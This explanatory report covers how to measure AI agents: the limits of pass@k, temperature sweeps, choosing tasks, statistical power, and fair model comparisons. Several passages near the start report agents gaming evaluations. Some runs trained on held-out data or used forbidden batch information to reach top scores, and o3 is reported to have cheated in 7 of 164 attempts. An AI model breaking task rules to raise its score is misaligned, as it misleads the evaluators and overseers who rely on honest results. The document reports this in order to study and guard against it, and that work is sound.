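Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. An agent that guesses at random on questions with four possible answers has a 25% chance of getting a given question right in one attempt, but a 94% chance of getting it right at least once in ten. Pass@k is close to meaningless for tasks like this. It works much better when a correct result is almost impossible to guess, such as the hidden flag in a hacking exercise or a program that passes a thorough set of tests.

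Even then, a success among k attempts is useful only if someone can pick it out. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the Python problems with one program each. With 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of them. When the researchers chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, only 44.5% of the problems were solved. A programmer therefore needs good tests to get close to the 77.5%.

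Pass@k also suits risk assessments of whether a model could do something dangerous at all. An attacker who can easily try a hundred times needs only one success and can see which attempt worked. If each failure might alert the defenders, a small k is more realistic. For an agent that deals with customers unsupervised, the success rate and pass^k are more informative, because every failure reaches a customer.

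A more serious problem is that the best of many attempts may have broken the rules. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this on one machine-learning task. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They could train it on one set of flights and check it on another, and the researchers then scored it on a million flights the agents never saw. The score was the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Three agents, each with two models, ran 52 times per model, for a total of 312 runs.

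In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules about data. In five, it trained the program on the flights meant only for checking it. In the other five, the program used information from the whole batch of flights, though it was supposed to predict them one by one. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Without them, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770.

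Seven of the 312 runs, about 2%, broke the rules and scored higher than every honest run. Drawing ten runs at random and keeping the best would raise the chance of ending up with one of these seven to roughly 20%. The rule-breaking had little effect on averages, since removing all ten runs that broke the rules hardly changed the gap between the best and worst pairings of agent and model.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also cite an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a research group. METR found that o3 cheated in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. Counting those attempts as successes would have raised o3's score well above that of human experts.

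Multiple attempts still helped after Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected the ones that broke the rules. They chose the best remaining program using the checking flights and scored it on the unseen ones, so a lucky score on the checking flights couldn't inflate the result. The median score rose from 0.741 with one attempt to 0.749 with three and 0.755 with ten. Most of the benefit was protection against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of scores about three times as much as the 95th.

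They tested only one task, and it had a continuous score. Most agent tests record only a pass or a fail, but a false success can distort pass@k on those tests too. If an agent fails a task nine times and passes on the tenth by cheating, that one pass adds 10 percentage points to the task's success rate and 100 to its pass@10. Evaluators who report pass@k should therefore read the trajectories of successful attempts before counting them, starting with the tasks the agent solved only once.

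## How to run a small parameter sweep before the full evaluation

A parameter sweep runs an agent a few times at each of several settings to see how its score changes. The joint government test recommended a quick sweep for each model before the full evaluation, but did not specify how many tasks a sweep needs. By a rough calculation, a few hundred attempts are usually enough to spot a temperature that badly lowers a model's score, but not to tell the best temperature from one that scores a few points worse.

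A temperature sweep can go like this:

1. Choose the score to maximise, either the success rate or pass@k for a fixed k.
2. Set aside some tasks for the sweep and keep them out of the full evaluation.
3. Choose about five temperatures, including the one the model's developer recommends.
4. Run the same tasks at every temperature.
5. Compare the temperatures task by task.
6. Drop any temperature that is clearly worse.
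7. Spend the remaining attempts on the others.
8. Choose one temperature and record the reasons.
9. Run the full evaluation at that temperature on the other tasks.

These steps fit the advice in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025). Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. In its checklist, the institute advises researchers to set a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning. In a temperature sweep, the developer's recommended value is a natural baseline. The institute's researchers also report changes that didn't help, so colleagues don't repeat them.

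### Choosing the score and the temperatures

Some models don't accept a temperature setting. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tried to run eight models at temperature 0 but couldn't set it for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which ran at their providers' defaults. For such models, an evaluator can use the same procedure to sweep another setting, such as reasoning effort.

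The choice of score affects how large the sweep must be. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of ten tasks. The success rate counts all 50 attempts, so its standard error is at most 7 percentage points. Pass@5 records only whether any of the five attempts solved the task, so there are ten results and the standard error can be as high as 16 points. Reducing it to 7 points would take five times as many attempts.

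Success rate and pass@5 also need tasks of different difficulty. A task that the agent solves half the time is ideal for comparing success rates. But the agent has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so it is of little use for comparing pass@5, which needs harder tasks.

The sweep should cover the range of temperatures the evaluator would be willing to use. If the developer recommends 0.7, the evaluator could try 0, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. In the joint test, most of Model E's decline probably came above 1.0, so a sweep that stopped at 1.0 would probably have missed most of it. That matters only if the full evaluation might use a temperature above 1.0.

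A finer grid costs more and may not help, because many settings do about equally well. *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) tested ways of choosing between configurations that each combined a model, a temperature, a length limit and a prompting method. Even in the complete data, the average scores of many configurations were tied or nearly tied. The paper therefore used only 14 configurations in its experiment on identifying exactly which were best: seven models, each at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0.

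The number of attempts grows quickly when a sweep tests combinations of settings. In their hacking experiment, Shao and colleagues tried six temperatures and eight values of top-p, but varied them separately. Testing all 48 combinations would have taken 2,400 attempts at 50 per combination.

A cheaper method is hill climbing, which *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) used to tune an add-on for a coding agent. It starts from default values and changes each setting separately. If a change gives better results, the new value becomes the default for the next round. In a small sweep, though, a lucky result can make a worse value the new default.

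Everything else should match the full evaluation. A lower token limit would make the sweep cheaper, but it would cut off long attempts and could favour a temperature that suits short ones. Reasoning effort should match because higher temperatures improved gpt-oss:20b's results with medium effort but worsened them with low effort.

### Choosing the tasks

A task helps compare two temperatures only if the agent is more likely to solve it at one than at the other. Attempts are wasted on a task that the agent always solves or never solves at either temperature. Some tasks are like this because of how they were built. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent can pass 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench by doing nothing. One task in their own benchmark required more output than the token limit allowed, and all six models that tried it scored below 0.13 out of 1.

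Tasks of medium difficulty usually give the most information. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the information in one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to about half its maximum at 15% and 85%. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used this to shorten agent benchmarks by keeping only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, but predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable.

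A temperature sweep should include tasks that the tested model almost always or almost never solves at its usual temperature, as well as tasks it solves only some of the time. Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 tasks at 0.7, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the other 40. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowers its success rate on the first group to 80%, leaves the middle group at 50% and raises the last group to 5%. Its success rate over all 100 tasks falls by 6 percentage points, because it loses 8 points on the first group and gains 2 on the last. A sweep on only the middle 20 tasks would show no change.

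Focusing on tasks of medium difficulty can also give a misleading estimate of what the full run will cost. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) found that doing so underestimated the cost of a full run on a set of SWE-bench tasks by 20.4%.

It is better to choose tasks with a range of difficulties, judged by other agents' results. Shao and colleagues did this when they built CTFTiny, the set of 50 exercises in their hacking experiment. They started from a larger benchmark, NYU CTF Bench, and judged how easy each exercise was by how many of 12 earlier configurations had solved it. The configurations used different models, planning methods and tools.

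| Difficulty | Configurations that solved the exercise, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Hard | 0–3 |
| Moderate | 4–6 |
| Easy | 6–9 |
| Very easy | 9–12 |

The published bands overlap at 6 and 9, but the method is simple and doesn't depend on the model in the sweep. Shao and colleagues tried to avoid exercises that were trivial or nearly impossible, and their final 50 include exercises from every band.

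Even a well-balanced set won't suit every model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 of the 50 exercises, but Llama 4 Maverick solved only 4. If Llama has almost no chance on the other 46, a temperature sweep would in effect compare its results on four exercises. Evaluators can check for this by running the model once on each task at the recommended temperature. If it solves nearly all or nearly none, they can switch to a harder or easier set. They should replace the whole set, because choosing individual tasks by the model's own results would bring back the bias.

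### What 250 attempts can show

Testing five temperatures with five attempts at each of ten tasks takes 250 attempts. A full run in the joint test took 1,190, with ten attempts at each of 119 tasks. Ndzomga gives a median cost of $3.26 per task for agents on SWE-bench Verified, with a range from $0.08 to $32. At the median, the sweep would cost about $800 and the full run about $3,900.

With 50 attempts at each temperature, the standard error is up to 7 points for each success rate and up to 10 points for the difference between two of them. A measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or about 28 points, for the sweep to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

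Few known temperature effects are that large. The sweep would detect a drop in success rate from 67% to 41%, which Model E may have had on Intercode, about three times in four. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 than at 1.0 in the simpler scaffold, and the sweep would detect that difference only about one time in four.

An evaluator can still make a good choice without a significant result. With 50 attempts at each temperature, DeepSWE-preview would have about a 90% chance of scoring higher at 1.0 than at 0. If the true scores at two temperatures differ by 2 points, the better temperature has only about a 58% chance of coming out ahead, but choosing the wrong one would lower the expected score by just 2 points.

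Finding such a small difference reliably takes far more attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates how many times each agent must run the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The numbers below assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in the KTH experiment.

| True difference | Runs of 500 tasks per setting | Attempts per setting |
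|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 500 |
| 5 points | 2 | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | 4,500 |
| 1 point | 36 | 18,000 |

Testing five temperatures with enough attempts to detect a 2-point difference between any two would take 22,500 attempts, about 19 times as many as the joint test's full run. A sweep that large makes little sense as preparation for a full run.

The score on a small test can change substantially by chance. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 once on each of 15 retail tasks from τ-bench at temperature 0, and it solved 11, a score of 0.733. When they reran the same tasks with identical settings, it solved 13, or 0.867. If they had changed the temperature between the two runs, the 13-point gain would have looked like an effect of temperature.

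The winning setting's score in the sweep is also likely to be higher than its score in the full evaluation, because it was chosen as the highest of several noisy scores. If five temperatures are equally good, the highest of their five scores will on average be 1.16 standard errors (about 8 points here) above their true success rate. The excess would be about 4 points with two temperatures and about 16 with 48 combinations of temperature and top-p.

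To reduce the risk of choosing a temperature that scored best by chance, the evaluator can keep the recommended one unless another beats it by a wide margin. If all five temperatures are equally good, requiring a 20-point margin would lead to a needless change less than one time in ten. This rule may miss a modest improvement, but it lets the evaluator switch if the recommended temperature works badly on the tasks.

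### Comparing the temperatures task by task

Running the same tasks at every temperature prevents one temperature from looking better just because it got easier tasks. The evaluator can then average the differences across tasks. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of ten tasks at two temperatures, with these results.

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
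| Successes at 0.7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Successes at 1.15 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Difference | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 13 |

The success rate is 60% at 0.7 and 34% at 1.15, a difference of 26 points. The differences in the bottom row have a standard deviation of 1.49 attempts. Dividing this by √10 gives a standard error of 0.47 attempts out of five, or about 9 points. With ten tasks, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, which here is from about 5 to 47 points. The higher temperature almost certainly lowers this agent's success rate, but the drop could be small or large.

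With only one attempt per task at each setting, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that the agent solved at one setting but not the other. If the settings are equally good, the agent is equally likely to have solved each of these tasks at either one. The τ-bench rerun had two such tasks, both solved in the same run, which would happen by chance half the time. With five such tasks, all would favour the same setting by chance about 6% of the time, and with six, about 3%, so a result significant at the 5% level requires at least six.

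Srinivasan and Menzies use this to calculate the smallest gap that could be statistically significant on a benchmark with one attempt per task. For 48 tasks it is 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points, and for ten tasks it would be 60 points. They compared 34 coding agents on 48 SWE-bench tasks, and about 40% of the pairs did not differ significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons.

For a fixed number of attempts, it is usually better to run more tasks than to repeat the same ones. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work on evaluation statistics at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Repeating tasks gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, but a sweep is meant to find a temperature that will work on other tasks. A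 temperature can help on some tasks and hurt on others, so the choice of tasks adds its own uncertainty.

Suppose a higher temperature raises the success rate by 30 percentage points on half of the tasks and lowers it by 20 on the rest. The average gain is 5 points, and the standard deviation of the effect across tasks is 25 points. The table shows the standard error of the measured difference for 50 attempts at each temperature and success rates near 50%.

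| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 12.7 points |
| 25 | 2 | 11.2 points |
| 50 | 1 | 10.6 points |

Going from 10 to 25 tasks gives most of the improvement, so 250 attempts are better divided among more tasks with fewer repeats, unless tasks are scarce or hard to set up. Pass@k is an exception because it needs at least k attempts at every task.

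### Pooling information

Pooling attempts in a statistical model can extract slightly more information from them. HiBayES did this in the joint test. NIST tested a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. For accuracy on all questions of a kind, the mixed model gave narrower confidence intervals than simpler methods. But it needed more assumptions about the data, and the benchmarks tested single answers instead of agents.

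In a sweep, the statistical model can pool results across both tasks and temperatures. Every attempt at a task, at any temperature, is evidence of how hard the task is. With five temperatures and five attempts at each, the statistical model can estimate a task's difficulty from 25 attempts instead of five. This helps most when the evaluator has tested some temperatures on more tasks than others, for instance after dropping a setting halfway through. If the evaluator has tested every temperature equally often on the same tasks, differences in difficulty mostly cancel out when comparing temperatures.

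The temperature with the highest measured score may owe part of its lead to luck. Pooling across temperatures corrects for this by pulling each score towards the average. Suppose the true success rates at different temperatures have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 7 points. The best estimate then keeps 5²/(5² + 7²), or about a third, of a temperature's measured distance from the average. A temperature that scored 12 points above average probably has a true advantage of about 4 points.

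The same correction can hide a temperature that severely hurts the model's performance. It would turn a score 30 points below average into an estimate only 10 points below. Some temperature effects are large, as with Model E and DeepSWE-preview, so the statistical model should assume that most effects are small but a few may be very large. Five temperatures are too few to estimate how large effects usually are, so this assumption has to come mainly from earlier sweeps.

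The evaluator can also assume that the score changes steadily with temperature and fit a straight line through all five scores. This lowers the standard error of the difference between the lowest and highest temperatures from 10 points to about 9. A straight line would be misleading for a model like E, whose score probably held up until 1.0 and then fell sharply. Pooling also can't make up for a sweep that is far too small, such as one with only ten tasks.

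### Dropping bad settings early

Temperatures don't all need the same number of attempts. In successive halving, the evaluator tries each setting a few times, drops the worse half, and divides the remaining attempts among the rest. With 250 attempts, an evaluator could make 20 at each of five temperatures, then 75 more at each of the best two.

Each finalist would end up with 95 attempts instead of 50, and the smallest difference an evaluator could detect between them would shrink from 28 points to about 20. If one temperature were 26 points worse than four equally good ones, it would have only about a 1% chance of reaching the second round. A temperature that is best by a few points could easily be eliminated in the first round, but that would lower the model's score only slightly.

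Srinivasan and Menzies tested this method on existing records of agent runs, revealing results to each strategy one at a time and counting the cost of each result. They considered a choice good if the agent was affordable and the data showed no significant difference between it and the best affordable agent. On SWE-bench, successive halving made a good choice 80% of the time after spending 6.6% of the cost of running every agent on every task. It was the cheapest method on six of seven benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the seventh.

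A temperature sweep probably can't save that much. The 34 SWE-bench candidates included different models and scaffolds, which usually differ far more than one model does at two temperatures. The test also assumed that evaluators know the cost of each attempt in advance. The method's advantage shrank when they didn't, and also when only the best agent counted as a good choice.

Running extra attempts for the finalists also helps to identify those that scored well by luck. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's scaffold and keeps the versions that score well. On all four benchmarks, choosing the final version by successive halving gave better results on separate test tasks than taking the version with the best score from the search.

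### Keeping the final tasks separate

The reported score should come from tasks not used in the sweep. Otherwise it is partly inflated by the luck that made the chosen temperature look best. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting the tasks into three non-overlapping sets.

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
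| Exploratory | A few tasks, such as 2 to 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the model's output |
| Tuning | 70–80% of tasks | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of tasks | The reported result only |

The exploratory set helps find faults before they waste money. The guide suggests using it to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores, since a hosting company may run a degraded version of the model. It also recommends starting with small runs to confirm that the software and logs work.

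A tuning set containing 70% of the tasks is hard to reconcile with the joint test's advice to use a handful. With 119 tasks, the tuning set would contain 83. Running each of them five times at each of five temperatures would take 2,075 attempts, far more than the 1,190 in the full run. It would also leave only 36 tasks for the reported result.

The two pieces of advice are for different kinds of test. The guide formally excludes agent evaluations, and single answers are much cheaper to collect than agent attempts. A large tuning set also makes more sense for prompts, because an evaluator may try dozens of versions, and the more versions there are, the more likely one is to look good by luck. The guide's footnote calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters.

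For a sweep of five temperatures, about 25 of the 119 tasks seem a reasonable compromise. With two attempts per task, the sweep takes 250 attempts and leaves 94 tasks for the full evaluation. If the full evaluation used only 30 tasks, the standard error of its score would be about 1.8 times as large. The evaluator should divide the tasks at random within each difficulty band, so that both sets have a similar mix of easy and hard tasks.

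After choosing a temperature, the evaluator should fix it and record the model version, the other settings and the results at every temperature tested. The guide recommends keeping a record of discarded settings so readers can judge whether the final choice was fair. The chosen temperature will often score lower in the full evaluation than it did in the sweep, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the evaluator responds by trying another temperature on the full evaluation's tasks, those tasks become part of the tuning set, and the reported score has to come from new tasks.

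## Comparing models under shared settings or settings tuned for each

Running two models at the same temperature can reverse their order, even though it can look fairer than tuning each model separately, which usually means comparing them at different temperatures. Such a reversal happened in the experiment behind *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which tested each model at its recommended temperature and at 0.

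| Scaffold | Temperatures | DeepSWE-preview | Qwen3-32B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | Recommended (1.0 and 0.6) | 34.4% | 23.9% | DeepSWE-preview by 10.5 points |
| R2E-Gym | 0 for both | 19.2% | 22.3% | Qwen3-32B by 3.1 points |
| nano-agent | Recommended (1.0 and 0.6) | 31.4% | 16.4% | DeepSWE-preview by 15.0 points |
| nano-agent | 0 for both | 20.4% | 16.4% | DeepSWE-preview by 4.0 points |

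Random variation between runs doesn't explain the reversal. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so Qwen3-32B's lead of 3.1 points has a standard error of about 0.7 points on these 500 tasks. For coding tasks of this kind in general, the standard error could be as high as 2.6 points, so Qwen3-32B might not lead on a different set of tasks. It is much more certain that DeepSWE-preview loses most or all of its lead at temperature 0.

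DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, so comparing the two also measures the effect of that training. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 44% more tasks than Qwen3-32B at the recommended temperatures. At temperature 0 it did worse than Qwen3-32B, even though its developers had used R2E-Gym for the training. In the nano-agent scaffold, it still did better than Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.

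With three models and two scaffolds, the experiment had six pairings, and only this one reversed. The size of a lead could still change a lot. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview were practically tied at their recommended temperatures (34.9% and 34.4%), but Devstral-2 led by 16 points when both ran at 0. All the large changes involved DeepSWE-preview. The models shared only one temperature, 0, so these data don't show how the three would compare at 1.0.

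### Three ways to choose the settings

| Policy | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared configuration | Repeating a test over time, or swapping models in a product that will not otherwise change | The shared settings may suit one model better than another |
| Each developer's recommended settings | Estimating what ordinary users will get | Recommendations are often incomplete and may not fit the tasks |
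| Settings tuned for each model by the same procedure | Finding out what each model could do | More expensive, and unfair if one model gets more tuning |

A shared configuration is the simplest to describe and repeat. Once it is fixed, the evaluator can't give a favourite model better settings. Zhu and colleagues, for example, ran every model in *UniACE* at temperature 0 with at most 20 steps.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) standardised less of the configuration but tested more widely. They built a common system for running agents and used it to test nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The work took 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because people had tested the models in different scaffolds. They had tested four or more of the models in the same scaffold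 on only two of the nine benchmarks.

Identical conditions can favour one model over another. The prompt in AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells the agent not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which withheld answers even after finding the information it needed. A model that followed the instruction less closely would have had an advantage.

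Shared tools and procedures can have the same effect. In *PublicAgent*, Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) built a system that answers questions from public data using four specialised agents, which clarify the question, find a dataset, analyse it and write a report. They tested it with five models on 50 questions and removed agents to see what each contributed. The analysis agent's win rate ranged from 42% to 96% depending on the model. They concluded that designers need to fit such a system to the model it runs on.

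It is also hard to predict which model a shared scaffold will help most. At the recommended temperatures, moving from nano-agent to R2E-Gym raised Qwen3-32B's score by 7.5 points and DeepSWE-preview's by 3.0, even though DeepSWE-preview was trained in R2E-Gym.

The evaluator also has to choose the shared values. Someone who wanted Qwen3-32B to win could pick R2E-Gym and temperature 0 and truthfully say that both models ran under the same conditions.

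Using each developer's recommended settings avoids this problem, costs nothing extra, and gives developers less reason to complain that the test was unfair. The KTH team took DeepSWE-preview's temperature from its model card, Devstral-2's from its release announcement, and Qwen3-32B's from the settings its developers used in their own evaluations.

Such recommendations rarely cover everything an agent needs. For example, the KTH team raised Qwen3-32B's context limit, the amount of text it can take in at once, to 65,536 tokens, and the scaffolds set the limits on tool calls. Developers may also have chosen a temperature for chat, or because it scored well on the same benchmark the evaluator plans to use. In the second case, the model has already had some tuning on the test tasks, and the other models may not have.

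Tuning settings for each model is the best choice when a test is meant to measure what a model could do. If a government wants to know whether a model could help someone break into computer systems, a low score at a bad temperature is weak evidence that it couldn't, because an attacker can try another temperature.

The main drawback of tuning settings for each model is cost. A 250-attempt sweep for each of Kapoor and colleagues' nine models on each of their nine benchmarks would have taken 20,250 attempts, almost as many as their whole project. At their average of about $1.84 per attempt, the sweeps would have cost roughly $37,000. Organizers of a large leaderboard might therefore do better to use recommended settings and tune only where there are signs of trouble, such as an agent that keeps repeating itself.

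### Keeping the tuning fair

Tuning can favour whichever model gets more of it. A company that compares its new model with a rival's has an obvious reason to spend weeks tuning its own and run the rival's at default settings. Uneven tuning can also happen without any intent to mislead, since the company's engineers know their own model best.

Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem before language-model agents existed, when they were comparing ways of building and training models. These methods have settings too, such as how large a correction the model makes after each batch of examples. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retested several language-model designs, using a large automated search to find good settings. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, did better than more recent designs that had seemed to improve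 on it.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues found something similar for a family of image generators in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018). With enough tuning and restarts, most of the generators reached similar scores, which suggests that some of the reported progress had come from extra tuning rather than better methods. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues identified several comparisons in which the conclusion would have changed with a larger or smaller computing budget.

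Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the expected best score for each size of tuning budget. The same idea works for temperature. Suppose model X scores 50%, 52%, 54%, 56% and 58% at five temperatures, and model Y scores 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, with no noise in the scores. The table shows the average best score for an evaluator who tries temperatures chosen at random.

| Temperatures tried | Model X | Model Y |
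|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 58% | 70% |

X leads if each model is tried at one temperature, and Y leads if each is tried at two or more. If X is tried at all five and Y at only one, X appears 8 points better on average, although Y is 12 points better when both are fully tuned.

Reporting the score on separate tasks removes the luck that comes from noisy sweep scores, but the model with more tuning still has a real advantage. In the earlier example, the true success rates at different settings have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 7 points. Choosing the best-scoring of five settings then gives an average real gain of about 3.4 points over a setting picked at random, and choosing the best of 20 gives about 5.4. Trying four times as many settings adds only about 2 points, so comparing a tuned model with an untuned one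 is more unfair than comparing two models tuned by different amounts.

An equal tuning budget should therefore mean trying the same number of settings for each model, with the same number of attempts per setting, on the same tasks. Equal spending would favour cheap models. In September 2025, according to Kapoor and colleagues, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the same money would have bought far more trials of Gemini. Equal working time is a reasonable rule for prompts, which people often write by hand, but it doesn't make the comparison much fairer if the evaluator already knows one model well. An automated search, as in the study by Melis and colleagues, largely avoids that problem.

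The evaluator should also fix the procedure before seeing any results, including the range of temperatures, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing the winner. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to try one more setting for a model that did worse than expected. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations. In its version, evaluators write down and approve the planned experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before setting up the model for testing.

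Another objection is that a tuned score may overstate how well a model performs in ordinary use, because many users never change the temperature. The simplest answer is to report the score at the default settings beside the tuned one. This requires a second full run only if the two configurations differ, so an evaluator who keeps the recommended temperature unless another is clearly better will often need only one run.

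Reporting both scores also shows users how much the setting matters. Anyone about to deploy DeepSWE-preview would benefit from knowing that its score falls by more than a third at temperature 0, especially since many engineers choose 0 hoping for more predictable output.

Tuning for the highest success rate can also fail to give users the consistency they need. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of reliability, which included consistency, improved only slightly. A temperature that raises an agent's average success rate could likewise leave its consistency unchanged or reduce it. If the agent will work unsupervised, the evaluator could tune for pass^k instead.

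### What official guidance recommends

The network's July 2026 guide, its first best-practice document according to UK AISI, calls for the same scoring criteria and graders for every model but lets prompts and sampling settings depend on the evaluation's purpose. To find out what a model can do, evaluators need to find conditions under which it performs well. The network points out that testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it reveals little about what it could do with a suitable one.

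There is good reason to be stricter about scoring. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks that test whether models produce harmful content. The scoring method changed the results more than the prompts did, and the ranking of models in the middle of the table was unstable. Scoring probably varies less in the many agent benchmarks that use a program to check for a definite result, such as a hidden flag, but it is still important to be strict about the rules for counting a success.

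Evaluators should treat temperature and the number of attempts differently. Temperature affects how a model produces its answers, so it can reasonably differ between models. The number of attempts, the k in pass@k, is part of the scoring. According to the network's guide, the choice between pass@k, a majority vote and an average over attempts changes what the evaluation measures. An evaluator can compare one model at temperature 0.6 with another at 1.0, but not one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1.

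The number of submissions allowed within an attempt affects both what the agent does, since it can keep working after a wrong answer, and what counts as a success. The number of submissions and the feedback after each one should therefore be the same for every model, unless the evaluation is meant to compare whole products that handle submissions and feedback differently.

Token limits also affect cost and behaviour. The joint government test's advice to set the limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping works well here, because a limit that is high enough for every model can be the same for all of them without restricting any of them. When that is too expensive, the evaluator can report scores at several limits.

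NIST, the US standards institute, has also drafted guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covering language models and agents. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The network's guide still cited the draft in July, and NIST's early December list of recent AI work does not appear to include a final version.

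In the draft, Princeton University's researchers list four principles for designing an evaluation: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. External validity means that the test resembles real use, and performance optimisation is what other evaluators call elicitation. These principles can conflict. Comparability is easiest with shared settings, while performance optimisation calls for tuning, which makes costs harder to control. External validity may favour recommended settings, or whatever settings a particular company uses.

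An evaluator therefore has to decide which principle matters most for the question being asked. Under the draft, evaluators should also state the uncertainty in their results and not generalise beyond what they tested, as Smith reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). A claim comparing agents would then need to name the configuration. For the KTH results, "DeepSWE-preview solved more of these tasks at the recommended settings in both scaffolds" is accurate, but "DeepSWE-preview is better than Qwen3-32B" is too broad.

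The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in their own work, want the final version to add reliability as a fifth principle and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also recommend rewording prompts without changing the meaning and reporting how much the results change. Evaluators could vary temperature in the same way, reporting each model's score at, say, 0.2 above and below the chosen value. If the ranking stays the same across that range, the choice of temperature matters much less.

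### Models that do not accept a temperature

Some comparisons cannot use a shared temperature. Zhang and colleagues tried to run eight models at temperature 0, but two did not accept the setting, so a table headed "temperature 0" would have been accurate for at most six of them.

Even when every model accepts the same temperature, they won't be equally random, because some models have sharper probabilities than others. If one model in a comparison has a fixed temperature, it is usually better to run the others at their recommended temperatures and state that the fixed model used its provider's default. Setting the others to 0 makes little sense unless users will also run them at 0. An evaluator could instead replace the fixed model with an older version that still accepts a temperature, but the results might not apply to the current one.

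The available settings can also change without much warning. Kapoor and colleagues report that several scaffolds broke when OpenAI dropped support in o3 and o4-mini for a common parameter that lists phrases at which the model should stop writing. LiteLLM, the software they used to connect to different companies' models, initially did not support reasoning for GPT-5. An evaluator who repeats an old test on a new model should check that each setting still takes effect.

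Reasoning effort is often the most important setting left when temperature is fixed, but it is harder to equalize across models. Kapoor and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 with no reasoning and with high effort, and o4-mini with low and high effort. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, which was LiteLLM's default. OpenAI does not publish the token budgets for its effort levels, so two models run at "high" may do very different amounts of reasoning.

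More effort doesn't reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of their runs. This is weaker evidence of harm than it may sound, because noise alone would lower the score about half the time if effort made no difference. But it is a good reason not to assume that the highest effort level shows a model at its best.

According to the network's guide, however, higher reasoning effort generally improves performance, especially in areas such as advanced mathematics, but at a higher cost. Both findings could be right, because the guide is mainly about single answers, while Kapoor and colleagues tested agents, which can also use their tokens to try things and look at the results. The three models they tested date from 2025, and newer models may make better use of extra reasoning. For agents, the safest course is to include reasoning effort in the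 sweep.

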